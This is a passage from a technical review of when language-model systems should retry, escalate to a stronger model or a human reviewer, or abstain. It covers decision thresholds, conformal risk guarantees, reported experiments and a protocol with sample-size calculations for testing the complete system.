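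Overfitting was part of the problem, because the search often chose longer sequences that did better on the tuning questions but not on new ones. The benefit-trained embedding score lost the most, dropping 4.5 points on SimpleQA when the search could use up to five models. But even when Bouchard tuned and tested mean negentropy on the same questions, which removes the loss from overfitting, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

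To test whether better scores would change this, Bouchard generated artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.9 for each model's own correctness. The real first-stage scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. With the artificial scores, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then made the scores depend partly on how many of the other seven models had missed the question, while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. When this dependence was as strong as the method allowed, the gains disappeared on all four benchmarks. On TriviaQA, the first score's AUROC for the final answer rose from 0.71 to 0.91, and the gain from the third model fell from 1.07 points to −0.04.

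Two models are therefore a sensible limit until tests on a system's own questions show that a third helps. However, the eight models tested were well behind the best current models, and a much stronger final model might solve some of the questions that all eight got wrong.

Developers who do use several stages can check their thresholds against another of Bouchard's results. At the best setting, the extra accuracy per extra dollar is the same at every threshold. If one stage gains 2 points per dollar and another gains 5, the system should escalate fewer questions at the first and more at the second. A search based on this principle came within 0.12 points of the test accuracy achieved by trying every combination of thresholds.

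*From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a cascade in which the weaker model learns, without retraining, from strategies that the stronger model supplies. This can reduce later escalations, but it also changes how often the weaker model is right, so developers need to recheck the threshold as the strategies accumulate.

### Handing over to a person

A person can take the strong model's place in the cascade. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule of the same form as Chow's for the simplest case, in which the person is always right. If L is the cost of the person's time and W the cost of a wrong answer, the system should hand over when:

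P(answer right) < 1 − L/W

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the system should keep an answer only when its probability of being correct is above 75%. If the predictor's scores are 10 points too high, the system will keep every answer with a true probability above 65%, and the extra mistakes will cost more than the avoided reviews would have.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability h, the same calculation gives:

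P(answer right) < h − L/W

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold in the example from 75% to 65%. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 35%, and most rejected answers may not be worth sending. The threshold depends on the reviewer's accuracy on questions whose answers were rejected, which are harder than average. Developers can estimate this accuracy by giving a sample of these questions to a second, more expert reviewer.

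Studies of escalation often ignore reviewer error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the human decision as correct, and Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that every hand-over produces a correct answer. Results based on these assumptions are upper limits on what a fallible reviewer would achieve.

Reviewers also have limited time. In the first worked example, the gate rejected 290 of 1,000 answers. If that is one day's traffic and the reviewers can handle 100 questions a day, the queue grows by 190 every day. Jitkrittum and colleagues include such a limit in their theory by capping the share of questions that the system may escalate. Under mild conditions, the cap has the same effect as a larger penalty for each escalation. The system should therefore send the 100 questions on which a person is expected to improve the answer most, which may not be the 100 with the lowest scores. If the reviewers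 are unlikely to know the answer to an obscure question, the system should send them one they can answer instead.

Some systems have no separate gate and let the language model choose when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a simple rule for making the prediction and stated how often the rule was right. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

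They varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time. A higher level means a more cautious model.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

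The figures come from straight lines fitted to the results. A value above 100% means the line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points, so reviewers could have much less work while more mistakes reached users.

These prompts didn't mention costs. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, the share of decisions that matched the best policy rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Extended reasoning alone made no difference, but combining it with the cost information raised the share to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the combination raised it from 64.7% to 87.1%.

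After fine-tuning on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made almost perfect decisions when the prompt stated its accuracy, even on a task that was not in the training data. The training had taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to judge its own answers. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and at a cost ratio of four only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

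A correctness predictor supplies the missing estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Once a system has a calibrated score, ordinary code can compare it with the threshold. Replacing the generator then doesn't silently change the escalation policy, although the predictor needs rechecking after the replacement.

### When to use the strong model throughout

A cascade costs more than using the strong model alone when the escalated share d exceeds 1 − c₁/c₂, with the costs defined earlier. For example, if the cheap model and its check cost a fifth as much as a strong answer, the cascade costs more when it escalates over 80% of questions.

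More often, the cascade costs less than the strong model alone but makes more mistakes. In the first worked example, the gate accepted 710 answers, of which 106 were wrong. Suppose the strong model would correct 70 of these and get 10 of the other 604 wrong. The cascade would then return 60 fewer right answers than the strong model alone. If a strong answer costs 3 cents and a cheap one with its check costs 0.1 cents, the cascade saves $20.30 per 1,000 questions, or about 34 cents for each right answer it loses. When a mistake costs more than that, the strong model alone is better. A stricter threshold reduces both the savings and the number of right answers lost, so a fair comparison should use the best threshold for each cost of error.

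Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on the hardest problems in MATH. The cheaper models were Llama 3.3-70B, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4.1, and each model's own P(True) was the score used to reject its answers. Rejected problems went to Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering. If waiting cost nothing, using Qwen3-235B alone was generally better than using a cascade once a mistake cost more than 10 cents.

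Cascades did better when time was valuable, because the reasoning model was much slower. The break-even cost of a mistake rose to $10 when a minute of waiting cost 50 cents, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10.

The exception was the cascade starting with Llama 3.1-405B, which beat the strong model alone in most of the scenarios tested, even when mistakes cost up to $10,000. Llama 3.1-405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3-70B but much better at detecting its own errors. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because Llama 3.1-405B also graded all the answers, though it had the reference answers when grading.

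Zellinger and Thomson explain the result with a formula for the cascade's error rate at a single threshold, which contains the same subtraction as Bouchard's identity. They treat the strong model's term as negligible in practice and compare cheap models by how closely escalation follows their errors. Ignoring that term works if the strong model rarely fails or its failures are unrelated to the score. In Bouchard's MATH results the two terms almost cancelled, so developers should grade both models on the same questions before choosing a cascade.

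## Combining retries with uncertainty-based abstention

Sometimes the stronger model fails too, or the reviewers have no time left. The system should then abstain, so it needs a rule for abstaining as well as one for retrying. Either rule can use the correctness predictor or an uncertainty score, and this choice determines which errors reach the user.

### Three ways to order the checks

| Order | Retry when | Abstain when | Errors that reach the user |
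|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty first | The generator's uncertainty is high | The new answers also score too low | Confident errors, plus bad retries that pass |
| Predictor throughout | The predictor rejects the answer | Attempts run out | Errors that the predictor accepts |
| Two scores | The predictor rejects the answer | The accepted answer is still too uncertain | Errors that pass both checks |

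Varshney and Baral's REToP first withholds answers based on the generator's uncertainty, then runs the correctness predictor only on the withheld questions, which takes little computation. But if the generator assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, such as that Upton Sinclair won the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature, the system returns that answer without running the predictor on it.

Gorbett and Jana sorted OLMo-7B's answers to exam questions by whether OLMo and a second model, Llama-8B, were each right. OLMo's own uncertainty was about the same in every group, but the answer's perplexity under Llama was about nine times higher when only OLMo was wrong than in the other groups. A system could therefore use a score from the second model to retry many of these errors, which it could not identify from OLMo's uncertainty.

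Using the predictor throughout catches some of the model's confident errors, but how well this works depends heavily on what the predictor knows. When Sedoc and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 15.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest. A system that used those verdicts to decide when to retry would replace the group of answers that was more often right.

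Sedoc and colleagues also compared two scores on the same 198 graduate-level science questions. The first, agreement, required eight sampled answers from Sonnet to match. The second required Haiku to accept Sonnet's defence of its answer after at least one challenge, without Sonnet changing that answer. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Answers accepted by | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
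|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement | 142 | 130 | 12 | 91.5% |
| Haiku | 129 | 116 | 13 | 89.9% |
| Both | 107 | 103 | 4 | 96.3% |

Haiku's verdict and agreement among the samples miss mostly different errors. Haiku rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, and the samples disagreed on 9 of the 13 questions where Haiku accepted a wrong answer. Requiring both checks also lowered coverage to 54%. There is no result for either check alone at that coverage, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining them. A system could use its retries on the 57 questions where only one check was satisfied, though Sedoc and colleagues did not test this.

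Most systems can sensibly start by using the predictor throughout, because readers are least likely to notice confident errors. An uncertainty score is worth adding as a second check if tests on labelled questions show that it catches errors the predictor accepts.

### The probability that justifies an answer

The rule for when to stop retrying also applies to a single answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and silence earns 0, an answer that is right with probability p earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the system should return it when:

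p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer costs 4, the threshold is 80%.

The threshold is higher while the system can still retry, because returning an answer gives up the chance of a better one. If a further attempt is worth v on average after paying for its computation, and the system discards rejected answers, it should return the current answer when:

p > (c + v) / (1 + c)

When c is 4 and v is 0.2, the threshold is 84%. After the last attempt, v is zero, so the threshold drops back to 80%. The system should therefore retry an answer with an 82% chance of being right early on, but return it if no attempts remain.

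Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this kind of rule without retries. In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so the best policy is to answer when p exceeds τ. Dividing these scores by 1 − τ gives the rule above with c = τ/(1 − τ). A τ of 0.65 gives a c of about 1.9, and a τ of 0.85 gives about 5.7.

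One experiment compared two estimates of p, the probability that an answer is correct, on short factual answers from Qwen3-14B: the model's own P(True) and the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers. Both were calibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions and tested on 2,000 others. At a threshold τ of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, with an error rate of 23.0% for P(True) and 16.2% for the trained predictor. At 0.85, the system using P(True) answered only two questions, while the one using the trained predictor answered 20.9%, with an error rate of 11.3%. Average coverage across the two thresholds was 20.2% with P(True) and 30.9% with the trained predictor, and the error rates over all returned answers were 23.0% and 14.5%.

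The rule failed on a different set of questions, NQ-Open, because the probabilities were wrong there. At a τ of 0.65, at least 65% of the returned answers needed to be right for the system to do better than always abstaining, but only 54% were. Strict exact-match grading explains part of the shortfall, since human review of a sample found many acceptable answers marked wrong. Even after applying the corrections, the results didn't show that answering was better than always abstaining.

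### What a score means after a retry

A similar problem occurs within one dataset once the system retries. The threshold c/(1 + c) stays the same, but a score that corresponded to an 80% chance of being correct on first attempts no longer does on retries, because the remaining questions are harder.

The earlier example with 700 easy and 300 hard questions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a score depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how hard the question is. If the score is calibrated on first attempts, an answer that scores 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. The generator's overall odds of being right were 1.94 to 1 in round one and 0.62 to 1 in round two. In round two, the odds for an answer with the same score therefore fall to 4 × 0.62/1.94, or 1.27 to 1, a probability of 56%.

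| Round | Generator right | Real meaning of a 0.80 score | Score needed for an 80% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66.0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 38.2% | 56% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 33% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22% | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.80 set on first attempts is therefore far too lenient for retries. It needs less correction if the predictor already gives lower scores to answers to hard questions, but real predictors do this imperfectly. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured how easy each question was by the average score a verifier gave to the other candidate answers, and grouped the questions accordingly. Among answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 75.6% were right in the hardest group, 93.4% in the middle one and 98.3% in the easiest. Retried questions probably come mostly from the hardest group.

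Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers creates another bias. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. On an easy question, 80% of answers get a high score, and 95% of those are right. On a hard question, only 10% get a high score, and 30% of those are right. With one answer per question, 450 answers score high and 88% of them are right, so a calibrated predictor gives them a score of 0.88.

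With ten independent answers per question, almost every easy question has at least one high-scoring answer, but so do 65% of the hard ones. About 826 questions now have a high-scoring answer, and only 69% of the selected answers are right. Each answer's score is the same as before, but a hard question with ten answers is more likely to have a wrong one that scores high.

*StartLux-Decision* proves that a calibrated verifier can't be underconfident on answers selected this way, though it is overconfident only under further conditions. In *Certified by Abstention*, Arjun Balaji (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems, using thresholds chosen to keep the error rate below a target. When the best of 32 answers was selected, the error rate was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four combinations of model and score that returned any answers. Restarting a check until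 it accepts an answer has a similar effect, as Sedoc and colleagues note about their own method.

### Recalibrating by round or as a whole

One remedy is to calibrate each round separately. Developers run the retry loop on labelled questions and, for each round, fit a curve from score to accuracy using the answers scored in that round. If later rounds contain too few answers, developers can instead fit a single regression on score and round number. The threshold c/(1 + c) then applies to the recalibrated probability. If a system returns the best of ten answers, its calibration data should also consist of best-of-ten answers.

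If the error rate is below 10% in every round, it is also below 10% overall, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each round. *StartLux-Decision* uses this argument for systems with several routes to an answer. The overall rate can also be below 10% when the third round's rate is higher, if there are enough correct answers from the first round.

The other remedy is to calibrate the generator, predictor and retries together as a single system with a few adjustable settings. A general method for this is Learn-then-Test, which *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes as choosing a threshold that keeps a risk below a target with a stated confidence. It works as follows for a retry system.

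1. List the combinations of threshold and attempt limit to consider.
2. Run the complete loop with each combination on the same labelled questions.
3. For each combination, calculate how likely such a low error count would be if the true risk were at the target.
4. Keep the combinations for which this probability is very small, allowing for the number tested.
5. Choose the one with the highest coverage.

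For example, suppose the target risk is 20% and a combination returns 500 answers, 80 of which are wrong. If the true risk were 20%, the chance of 80 or fewer errors would be about 1%.

Such a test needs a minimum number of accepted answers even when none are wrong. If the true risk is ρ, the chance that k accepted answers are all right is (1 − ρ)^k. With m combinations and an allowed failure probability of δ, the simplest correction requires this chance to be at most δ/m, which gives:

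k ≥ log(m/δ) / −log(1 − ρ)

Balaji calculates that, with 20 thresholds and a δ of 10%, a 10% error target requires 51 accepted answers if none are wrong, and a 5% target requires 104. If errors occur at half the permitted rate, the 10% target requires about 195. These counts include only accepted answers, so a system that answers half its questions needs about twice as many labelled questions.

With small calibration samples, the test often finds no acceptable threshold. Balaji used 67 to 158 calibration problems and set the target error rate at three quarters of each generator's ordinary rate. In 15 of 21 combinations of model and score, the standard test found a threshold in at most 10% of random calibration samples. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, which avoids dividing δ among them, raised average coverage from 5% to 16%.

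A guarantee of this kind can also mislead when the test rarely finds a threshold. Finding none counts as a success, because a system that answers nothing makes no errors. In one of Balaji's simulations, the test found a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds gave a risk above the target. The overall failure rate was still far below the permitted 10%, and most of the failures were small. Even so, developers should check how often their procedure finds a threshold as well as its stated confidence.

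### Conformal language modeling and its successors

Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution of the data. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a loop that builds a set of answers by sampling repeatedly from a language model. The loop discards a new sample if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

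Learn-then-Test sets the three thresholds, for similarity, quality and stopping. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration questions, the set contains an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions. This guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and new questions are drawn independently from the same distribution. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns no valid setting.

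Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and X-ray reports. The average failure rate stayed within the target on all three tasks. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

A retry system usually has to return one answer, but a guarantee on how often a set contains a correct answer doesn't identify which answer is right. For example, a set containing "Upton Sinclair" and "Sinclair Lewis" counts as a success if either is correct. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same objection and describes COIN, a method that uses upper confidence bounds to limit the error rate among accepted answers. This rate is harder to control than the failure rate of a set, because lowering the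 threshold can raise or lower it, depending on whether the next answer accepted is right.

Papers on conformal abstention often limit a different quantity, which Terven and colleagues point out is the chance of releasing a wrong answer, counted over all questions.

| Guarantee | A system that satisfies a 10% limit |
|---|---|
| On answer sets | Returns sets that contain an acceptable answer for 90% of questions, with any number of wrong answers beside it |
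| On wrong answers among all questions | Answers 20% of questions and gets half of them wrong |
| On risk | Answers 20% of questions and gets 2% of all questions wrong |

For a user who reads only the returned answers, the guarantee on risk is the relevant one.

More sampling can't always produce the desired guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that methods based on repeated sampling can't guarantee a higher success rate than the share of calibration questions that have a correct answer among their samples. If 20 samples include a correct answer for 85% of the questions, no stopping rule can guarantee 90%. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution the model's outputs are sampled from, instead of filtering or stopping afterwards.

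All of these guarantees depend on the labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this for database queries, where the choice of execution labels determines the reported risk. The guarantees also depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions. When Balaji applied calibrated thresholds to other benchmarks, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Reusing a first-round threshold in later rounds creates a similar shift toward harder questions. Calibrating the whole loop avoids that shift, because the labelled questions go through the same rounds as new ones.

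### Deferring on a mean and abstaining on a spread

Fanconi and van der Schaar describe a system with separate rules for deferring and abstaining. A small model answers first, and a language model then judges the answer. The Bayesian logistic regression described earlier, fitted to 100 labelled answers, converts the judge's probability of "yes" into a range of plausible probabilities. The mean of this range is the confidence, and its standard deviation is the uncertainty.

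The rule in Fanconi and van der Schaar's conference poster has three outcomes:

- If the small model's mean is high and its spread is low, the system returns the small model's answer.
- If the small model's mean is low, the large model answers, and the system returns that answer when its spread is low.
- Otherwise, a person answers.

They choose the thresholds to minimise a combined cost:

P(wrong answer returned) + λ₁ × average computing cost + λ₂ × P(abstention)

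In the experiments, λ₂ was 0.1, so the penalty for an abstention was a tenth of the penalty for an error. Computation aside, the system should therefore ask a person whenever an answer has less than a 90% chance of being right.

The main experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Fanconi and van der Schaar measured the extra accuracy per unit of extra cost, compared with using the large model for every question. The table shows the change in this measure, with standard errors, for a single judgement by each model.

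| Questions | Small model judges | Large model judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier school science | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
| Harder school science | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| US medical exams (MedQA) | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| Indian medical exams (MedMCQA) | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

The large model's judgements helped on school science but had no clear benefit on medicine. In a simulation of 1,000 questions per dataset, the system also adjusted its thresholds using people's answers to the questions it abstained on. Its total cost was lower than that of either model alone with its own abstention rule on three of the four datasets, with no clear gain on MedQA.

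The regression has only one input, the raw score, so the spread adds no independent evidence about whether an answer is right. It can't catch a confident error that the judge has scored highly. It mainly shows how well 100 examples determine the curve at that point. Under the rule as stated, the system could even return a large-model answer with an estimated 10% chance of being right, as long as the spread was small. A safer rule would also require the mean to exceed c/(1 + c), and would take any second score from another source, such as agreement among samples.

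### Answering better and withholding better

Two systems with the same coverage can differ in risk because one produces better answers or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate these two effects exactly, starting from a count of errors:

final errors = initial errors − (answers repaired − answers damaged) − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk at coverage C:

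risk = r₀/C − A − W × (1 − C)/C

r₀ is the error rate before any abstention. A is the net number of repaired answers divided by the number of questions answered, and W is the share of withheld questions whose initial answer was wrong. A measures the improvement in answering, and W measures the quality of withholding.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula to study TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain by scoring right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. They compared it with the original model using an external score to decide when to abstain, with the threshold set to give the same coverage. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, W was 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% when the external score was semantic entropy. With a weaker score, the average token log-probability, W was 59.47%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from A, which averaged 5.07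 percentage points. An external threshold leaves the answers unchanged, so its A is always zero.

They therefore trained the same models only to answer accurately and used an external score to decide when to abstain. Accuracy training reduced risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, by 3.55 points on average. The next table compares the combined method, with a hidden-state predictor as the external score, to three kinds of abstention training. Each row compares the two methods at the abstention-trained model's coverage.

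| Abstention training method | Its average risk | External score, original model | External score after accuracy training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Two of the three abstention-trained models did worse than an external score applied to the original model. TruthRL's results were much closer to those of the external approach. Across three versions of TruthRL's reward, accuracy training with external selection had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. Most of this difference came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

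The external score also makes coverage easier to control. TruthRL's three versions gave abstentions a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. A model that maximized its expected reward would answer when its chance of being right was above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. But in eight of the nine settings, the three versions' coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points.

Terven and colleagues found no reliable gain from the changes they tested in abstention training, and the results varied between training runs. Their 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for three runs of the trained predictor. The training budgets differed, so these results don't rule out abstention training as a workable method.

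Zhang and colleagues did not study retries, but their formula suggests that retrying can improve A as well as W, by replacing wrong answers with right ones, while thresholding alone can only improve W. In the first worked example, the gate kept 710 answers, and retrying the other 290 questions added 83 right answers and 68 wrong ones. If the new answers are equally accurate whether or not the first was right, the retry changes about 56 answers from wrong to right and about 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 33 right answers.

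Coverage is now 86%, with 174 wrong answers and 139 questions withheld. The initial answer was wrong for about 93 of the withheld questions, or 67%. Without retrying, a threshold could match this risk and coverage only if 126 of the 139 answers it withheld, or 91%, were wrong. Retrying can therefore compensate for a mediocre predictor, but only if it repairs more answers than it damages. In Varshney and Baral's experiment, it repaired a net total of only 29 answers, so most of the improvement came from W.

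### Questions with no correct answer

The calculation changes when a question has no correct answer. The generator can't repair anything, and every definite answer that the gate accepts is an error. If each attempt has an independent chance α of acceptance, the chance of returning a false answer within T attempts is:

1 − (1 − α)^T

With α at 0.2, the chance is 20% after one attempt, 36% after two, 59% after four and 89% after ten. The chance grows more slowly if the generator repeats the same answer and that answer gets the same score.

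*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and identified six kinds of question that call for abstention. The table adds an example of each and a suggested response.

| Kind of question | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who will win the Nobel Prize in 2090? | Say that nobody knows |
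| False premise | Why did Upton Sinclair refuse the 1930 Nobel Prize? | Correct the premise |
| Outdated knowledge | Who won the latest Nobel Prize? | Look it up |
| Subjective | Which laureate wrote the best novels? | Describe the different views |
| Missing context | How much of a drug prescribed per kilogram should my dog get? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | When did Sinclair win his prize? | Ask which Sinclair and which prize |

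Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A predictor that reads the reasoning might catch such cases, though the study did not test this.

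The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, among them GPT-4o, o1 and versions of DeepSeek R1, so the figures may not apply to current models. Whatever the exact figures, retry loops have a problem because a predictor trained only on answerable questions had no examples where every definite answer is wrong. Its usual α may be too low for such questions. Developers should include unanswerable questions in the training data and measure α on them separately.

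The gate also needs to accept justified refusals. Suppose a user asks what dose to give a dog but leaves out its weight. If the generator responds with a request for the weight, the predictor may score that response low because it contains no dose. The system then retries until it gets an answer based on a made-up weight. A simple safeguard is to stop retrying when a response identifies missing information, and pass that response to the user.

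Other questions have a correct answer that the model is unlikely to find. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, define H@k as the probability that k programs written for the same task are all wrong. If a developer samples n programs and s of them are correct, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k wrong programs divided by the number of ways to choose any k:

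H@k = C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

H@k is the chance that k attempts at a task all fail. With 2 correct programs out of 20, H@5 is about 0.55. A single wrong program is much weaker evidence than a high H@k that the model will fail the task, since the next attempt may succeed. The system abstains when it estimates that H@k is above a limit. It can't measure H@k on a new task without reliable tests, so it runs several programs on tests written by the model and checks how many behave alike. Learn-then-Test sets the thresholds, again assuming that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

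H@k is close to 1 for a task beyond the model's ability and exactly 1 for a task with no solution, so repeated failures don't distinguish the two. A stronger model may solve the difficult task, but it may invent an answer to the impossible one. A system should therefore check whether the question is answerable before the first retry, and use the record of failed attempts to decide whether to escalate to a stronger model.

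## Testing the complete system

Retrying rejected answers can fail to help even when the predictor is good, the second model is capable and the abstention rule is sensible. For example, both models may fail on the same questions. Developers therefore need to test the whole system against simpler systems that cost the same.

### A test protocol

1. Divide the questions into three pools, keeping repeated questions and paraphrases together.
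2. Train the predictor on the first pool, and use the same pool to list the thresholds, attempt limits and prompts worth trying.
3. Run the complete loop with each setting on the second pool and choose one.
4. Freeze everything and run the chosen system on the third pool.
5. Grade the answers with a grader that had no role in the training or the loop, and hide the scores and round numbers from it.
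6. Report coverage, risk and cost for the whole system, and the number and accuracy of new answers in each round.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) separates its data in this way, and takes even the candidate thresholds from the training pool. The third pool is necessary because the setting that did best on the second probably did so partly by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a score that ranks errors well does not by itself guarantee the error rate above a threshold chosen on calibration data. If developers change a prompt after seeing the final results, they need new test questions.

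If the predictor graded its own system, every answer it accepted would count as right. The same problem can arise less obviously when the gate and the final grading use the same tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that this would have hidden the wrong programs they found. Zhang and colleagues used one language model to judge answers during training and a different one to grade the test, so exploiting the first judge's weaknesses would not raise the generator's test score.

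The results by round are needed because total accuracy can hide losses in the later rounds, as in the earlier example with easy and hard questions.

### Four systems to compare it with

| Comparison system | What to hold equal | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictor with a lower threshold and no retries | Coverage | The extra answers were already good enough to release |
| Majority vote | Total cost and coverage | More sampling alone produced the gain |
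| Random escalation | Share of questions escalated | The stronger model helped, but the predictor's choices did not |
| Strongest affordable model for every question | Budget and coverage | A single model makes the system unnecessary |

Each system should be able to abstain. Otherwise the retry system may look better only because it skips the hardest questions. A majority vote can withhold an answer when too few samples agree, and a single strong model can have its own threshold for answering.

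A comparison at equal token use also needs to specify whether input tokens count. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier for mathematical reasoning with voting among sampled solutions. Per problem, the verifier used about as many output tokens as 8 solutions, but about as many total tokens as 19. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers that the verifier certified were right (87.6%). A vote that answered only when all eight samples agreed was right on 29 of 35 (82.9%). The difference is less than two answers in 35, so it doesn't show which method is better.

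Comparing systems that use different amounts of computation can obscure what a gate contributes. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a gate based on agreement used about 40 samples per science problem with a Qwen model, while ordinary voting used 64. The gate saved computation but did not improve accuracy, which was 36.8% with it and 36.9% without it.

If both models have answered all the test questions, the expected accuracy of random escalation can be calculated without a separate experiment. If the cheap model's accuracy is p₁, the strong model's is p₂ and the system escalates a share d, the expected accuracy is (1 − d)p₁ + dp₂. With accuracies of 70% and 85%, escalating a random 30% gives 74.5%. A system that uses a predictor to escalate the same share has to beat that figure. Bouchard used this random baseline for cascades.

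### How many questions a one-point difference needs

Suppose the system with a lower threshold and the retry system each answer 800 of 1,000 test questions. The first returns 96 wrong answers, a risk of 12%, and the second returns 88, a risk of 11%. The standard error of the first system's risk is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 800) = 0.0115, or 1.15 percentage points

If each system had answered a separate set of questions, the one-point improvement would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The retry system could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 points worse to 4 points better.

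Developers should give both systems the same questions and compare the results question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A question counts for the retry system if only the other system returned a wrong answer, and against it if only the retry system did. Most questions usually don't affect the comparison, because a retry system returns many of the same first answers as the system without retries.

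The result then depends on how many questions remain. If there are 16, the retry system did better on 12 and worse on 4. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the systems were equally good. If there are 40, the retry system did better on 24 and worse on 16, and the chance is about 27%.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it becomes:

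n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − D²) / D²

Here, s is the share of questions on which exactly one system returns a wrong answer, and D is the difference in wrong answers per question asked. In the example, D is 8 in 1,000, or 0.008.

| Questions per 1,000 on which only one system is wrong | Better with retries | Worse with retries | Test questions needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 12 | 4 | About 2,000 |
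| 40 | 24 | 16 | About 4,900 |
| 80 | 44 | 36 | About 9,800 |
| Separate questions for each system | | | About 20,000 for each |

A test with about 5,000 questions is a reasonable plan, and a pilot with 1,000 can show which row applies. To compare the systems, developers need to grade only the questions on which their outputs differ, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. They still need to grade a sample of the identical answers to estimate each system's risk.

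The test needs more questions if many are about the same document, because they provide less information than unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for this. Comparing the retry system with all four alternatives also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by four, which requires about 42% more questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives methods for testing several systems together.

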